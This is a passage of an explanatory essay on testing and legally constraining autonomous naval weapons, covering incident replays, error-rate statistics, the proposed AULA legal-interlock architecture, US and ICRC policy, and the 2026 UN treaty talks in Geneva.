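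A small boat racing towards a warship falls between the two cases. The weapon is defending the ship, but the surrounding traffic is like that of a busy harbour. In 2012 the *Rappahannock*'s crew had less than two minutes, which was enough time to give a warning but perhaps not enough for the boat's crew to understand it. No default is safe for both the warship and the boat. The best protection is to start warning earlier and, where possible, to keep the warship away from fishing grounds and ferry routes.

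### Testing the order

One way to test the order is to replay past incidents and see what the weapon would have done. The replays need to include real attacks, because a weapon that never fired would pass any test that included only innocent victims. The table applies the six clauses to four incidents, assuming the small boats have the same hull as the enemy's attack boat.

| Incident | What the weapon would probably do | Result |
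|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank trawlers, 1904 | Hold fire, because trawlers aren't on the list | Correct |
| Bombing of the *Cole*, 2000 | Hold fire, because the boat came alongside like ordinary harbour traffic | Missed threat |
| *Narwal*, 1982 | Hold fire, though it might report the shadowing | Missed threat |
| *Rappahannock*, 2012 | Fire after the warnings, unless the lieutenant stopped it | False engagement |

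The order does better than the Russian fleet did, but it repeats the mistake made off Dubai and lets the bombers through. An engineer could add clauses until all four results were correct, but this would prove little because the engineer already knew the answers. It is better to keep some incidents for the final test only, as developers do with a classifier's examples. A replay also can't show how people would have reacted to a different rule. The fishermen off Dubai might have turned away if the warning had been clearer, but in a replay their boat always follows its recorded course.

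Trials at sea can test reactions. They should include innocent vessels that are rare in ordinary traffic, such as a boat with a dead engine, a speeding rescue craft or a warship that surrenders halfway through an attack. Testers should use these vessels far more often than they would appear in real traffic, without telling the operators which runs will include them. They should report the results separately for each type of vessel, because a single average would hide the failure if the weapon handled every ferry correctly but attacked every rescue boat.

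Testing a weapon without seeing an error only puts an upper limit on its likely error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p) to the power n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so n error-free trials show with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. After 300 error-free trials with rescue boats, the weapon might still attack about one in a hundred.

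To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the navy would need about 30,000 passes without an error. It could collect them by installing the weapon with its firing circuit disconnected and recording every vessel it would have attacked. This would take 60 days in a harbour where 500 boats pass each day. The number of independent tests would be smaller, because many of the same boats would pass every morning.

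An error rate of 1 in 10,000 observations can still mean that most of a weapon's engagements are wrong. Suppose that a real attacker comes once in 100 days and the weapon always stops it. In those 100 days the weapon also observes 50,000 harmless passes and wrongly attacks five of them. Five of its six engagements, or 83 per cent, are therefore wrong. Before the test begins, the navy should set limits on both the error rate per observation and the share of engagements that are wrong, since otherwise it will be tempted to quote whichever figure looks better afterwards.

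Reducing the share of wrong engagements to one in five would require an error rate of 1 in 200,000. Demonstrating that rate would take 600,000 passes without an error, or more than three years in the same harbour, and the traffic would have changed by then. Testing can expose a bad order fairly quickly, but it can't prove that an order for a crowded bay is safe. The expiry time and the officer on watch are therefore still necessary after the weapon has passed its tests.

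### Rules of engagement that hardware enforces

A written order is useful only if the weapon follows it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would check an AI system's actions against legal instructions before the AI takes them. Most of the proposal concerns commercial AI agents, but part of it covers military use.

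Under AULA, a defence department first registers each autonomous system under a responsible organisation. A planner then writes the mission in the ordinary format for military orders and attaches a programmable clause to each relevant paragraph. The clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. Once an officer has approved the plan, a component called a legal interlock tests each act against the clauses and then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a named commander. In a physical machine, a separate chip would enforce the result.

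Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with an unarmed search-and-rescue drone in a fictional mountain exercise. The drone receives its clauses before launch, so the chip can block a forbidden manoeuvre even when the terrain blocks the radio link. The drone's authority to continue ends at the limits set in the plan. If a commander cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the cancellation takes effect only when the link returns.

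For more dangerous decisions, a plan could require several officers' interlocks to agree before the system uses force. The system would also record who approved what, under which orders and on what data. AULA is so far a design, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions. They leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

If AULA enforced the bay order and every component worked, it could give good assurance on the clauses about time, contact and the officer on watch. Those clauses depend mostly on the system's own clock, link and records. The weapon would stop after 72 hours even if the admiral had forgotten about it. AULA could also detect changes to the weapon's software since its legal review, which would help with testing because results from one version may not hold for the next.

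The interlock could guarantee much less about the target class and the evidence of hostility, because those clauses depend on sensor readings. If the classifier labels a fishing boat as an attack boat and reports that the boat ignored a warning, the interlock will apply the rule correctly and still allow the shot.

AULA's interlock can refuse information if it can't verify the source or if the digest, a short code that changes when a file is altered, doesn't match. This would catch some forged or corrupted data, but not a genuine reading that people had misunderstood. For example, the mines off North Vietnam in 1972 measured a real change in the magnetic field, and nobody had tampered with them.

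A clause can also be wrong even when the machine follows it exactly. The Patriot system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles matched a British Tornado, so enforcing them more strictly would not have stopped the system from firing on the aircraft.

Requiring several officers to agree helps only if they have separate evidence. Suppose each of two officers wrongly approves one shot in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve the same wrong shot once in 10,000 cases. If both look at the same false track, the rate may stay close to one in a hundred.

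The records may be the most useful part. In a dispute like the one over the boats sunk near Hormuz on 4 May 2026, a sealed record could help settle what the crews saw, if the government holding it released it. The record would also give engineers another incident to replay.

### What policy requires now

No treaty requires an order like the admiral's to have these clauses. The ICRC wants a treaty that would restrict the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an attack, and the situations in which a weapon may operate. It would also require effective supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. It would ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, and those whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

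These limits are stricter than the rewritten order. They rule out places where civilians are present, so no wording could make the weapon acceptable in a bay with a fishing port and a ferry terminal. The limit on targets would probably also remove the 12-metre attack boat from the target list, because a boat with a common civilian hull becomes military through its use. That would spare the last two innocent vessels in the table, but the navy would then need another way to deal with small attackers, probably crewed patrol boats.

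American policy is more permissive. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Tan, the phrase has no formal or agreed definition and does not mean constant control. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon. A commander could satisfy the standard by keeping a lieutenant on watch, or perhaps by planning carefully before the launch and leaving nobody on watch.

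The 2023 directive calls for realistic trials, including against opponents who adapt. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get operator input. This requirement resembles the bay order's clauses on expiry and lost position, although the directive excludes mines. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the policy makes certain senior officials responsible for overseeing development, testing, fielding and use, but that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through its review. Outsiders therefore can't judge how demanding the review is.

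The 2023 text may be out of date. An update was ordered in June, but in November Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence of whether it had happened. The White House memorandum also requires a review every year.

### The states that oppose a treaty

The main international talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group worked under a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair later told delegates (United Nations transcript). A review conference in Geneva in November then had to decide what to do next.

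Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says that 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

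Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. The United States largely prefers that each state impose its own controls in line with the law of armed conflict, and at the conference it favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia also cited its own earlier paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Britain did not back the Irish-led statement.

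The opponents reasonably object that a treaty could hardly set the same figures for all waters, since a five-minute warning may suit a bay and be useless on the open ocean. But a treaty could require every order to have an expiry time, a named officer and a way for innocent vessels to leave, and let commanders choose the figures. It would probably need upper limits as well, because the 1907 convention's undefined "limited time" for moored mines shows the weakness of leaving figures open.

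The claim that existing law is enough is less convincing. The duty of distinction applies to the officer who activates a weapon, but the ICRC and scholars such as Wood disagree about whether that officer may accept a known rate of mistaken attacks on civilians. Settling this may take a treaty rather than more discussion among lawyers.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other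 reports agree on the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward. It is at least a small step, because the experts can now draft an instrument instead of a list of elements for one. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The consensus required in Geneva is even harder to reach than the majority needed at The Hague in 1907, because a single state can block a proposal that every other state supports.

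According to JURIST, the expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.
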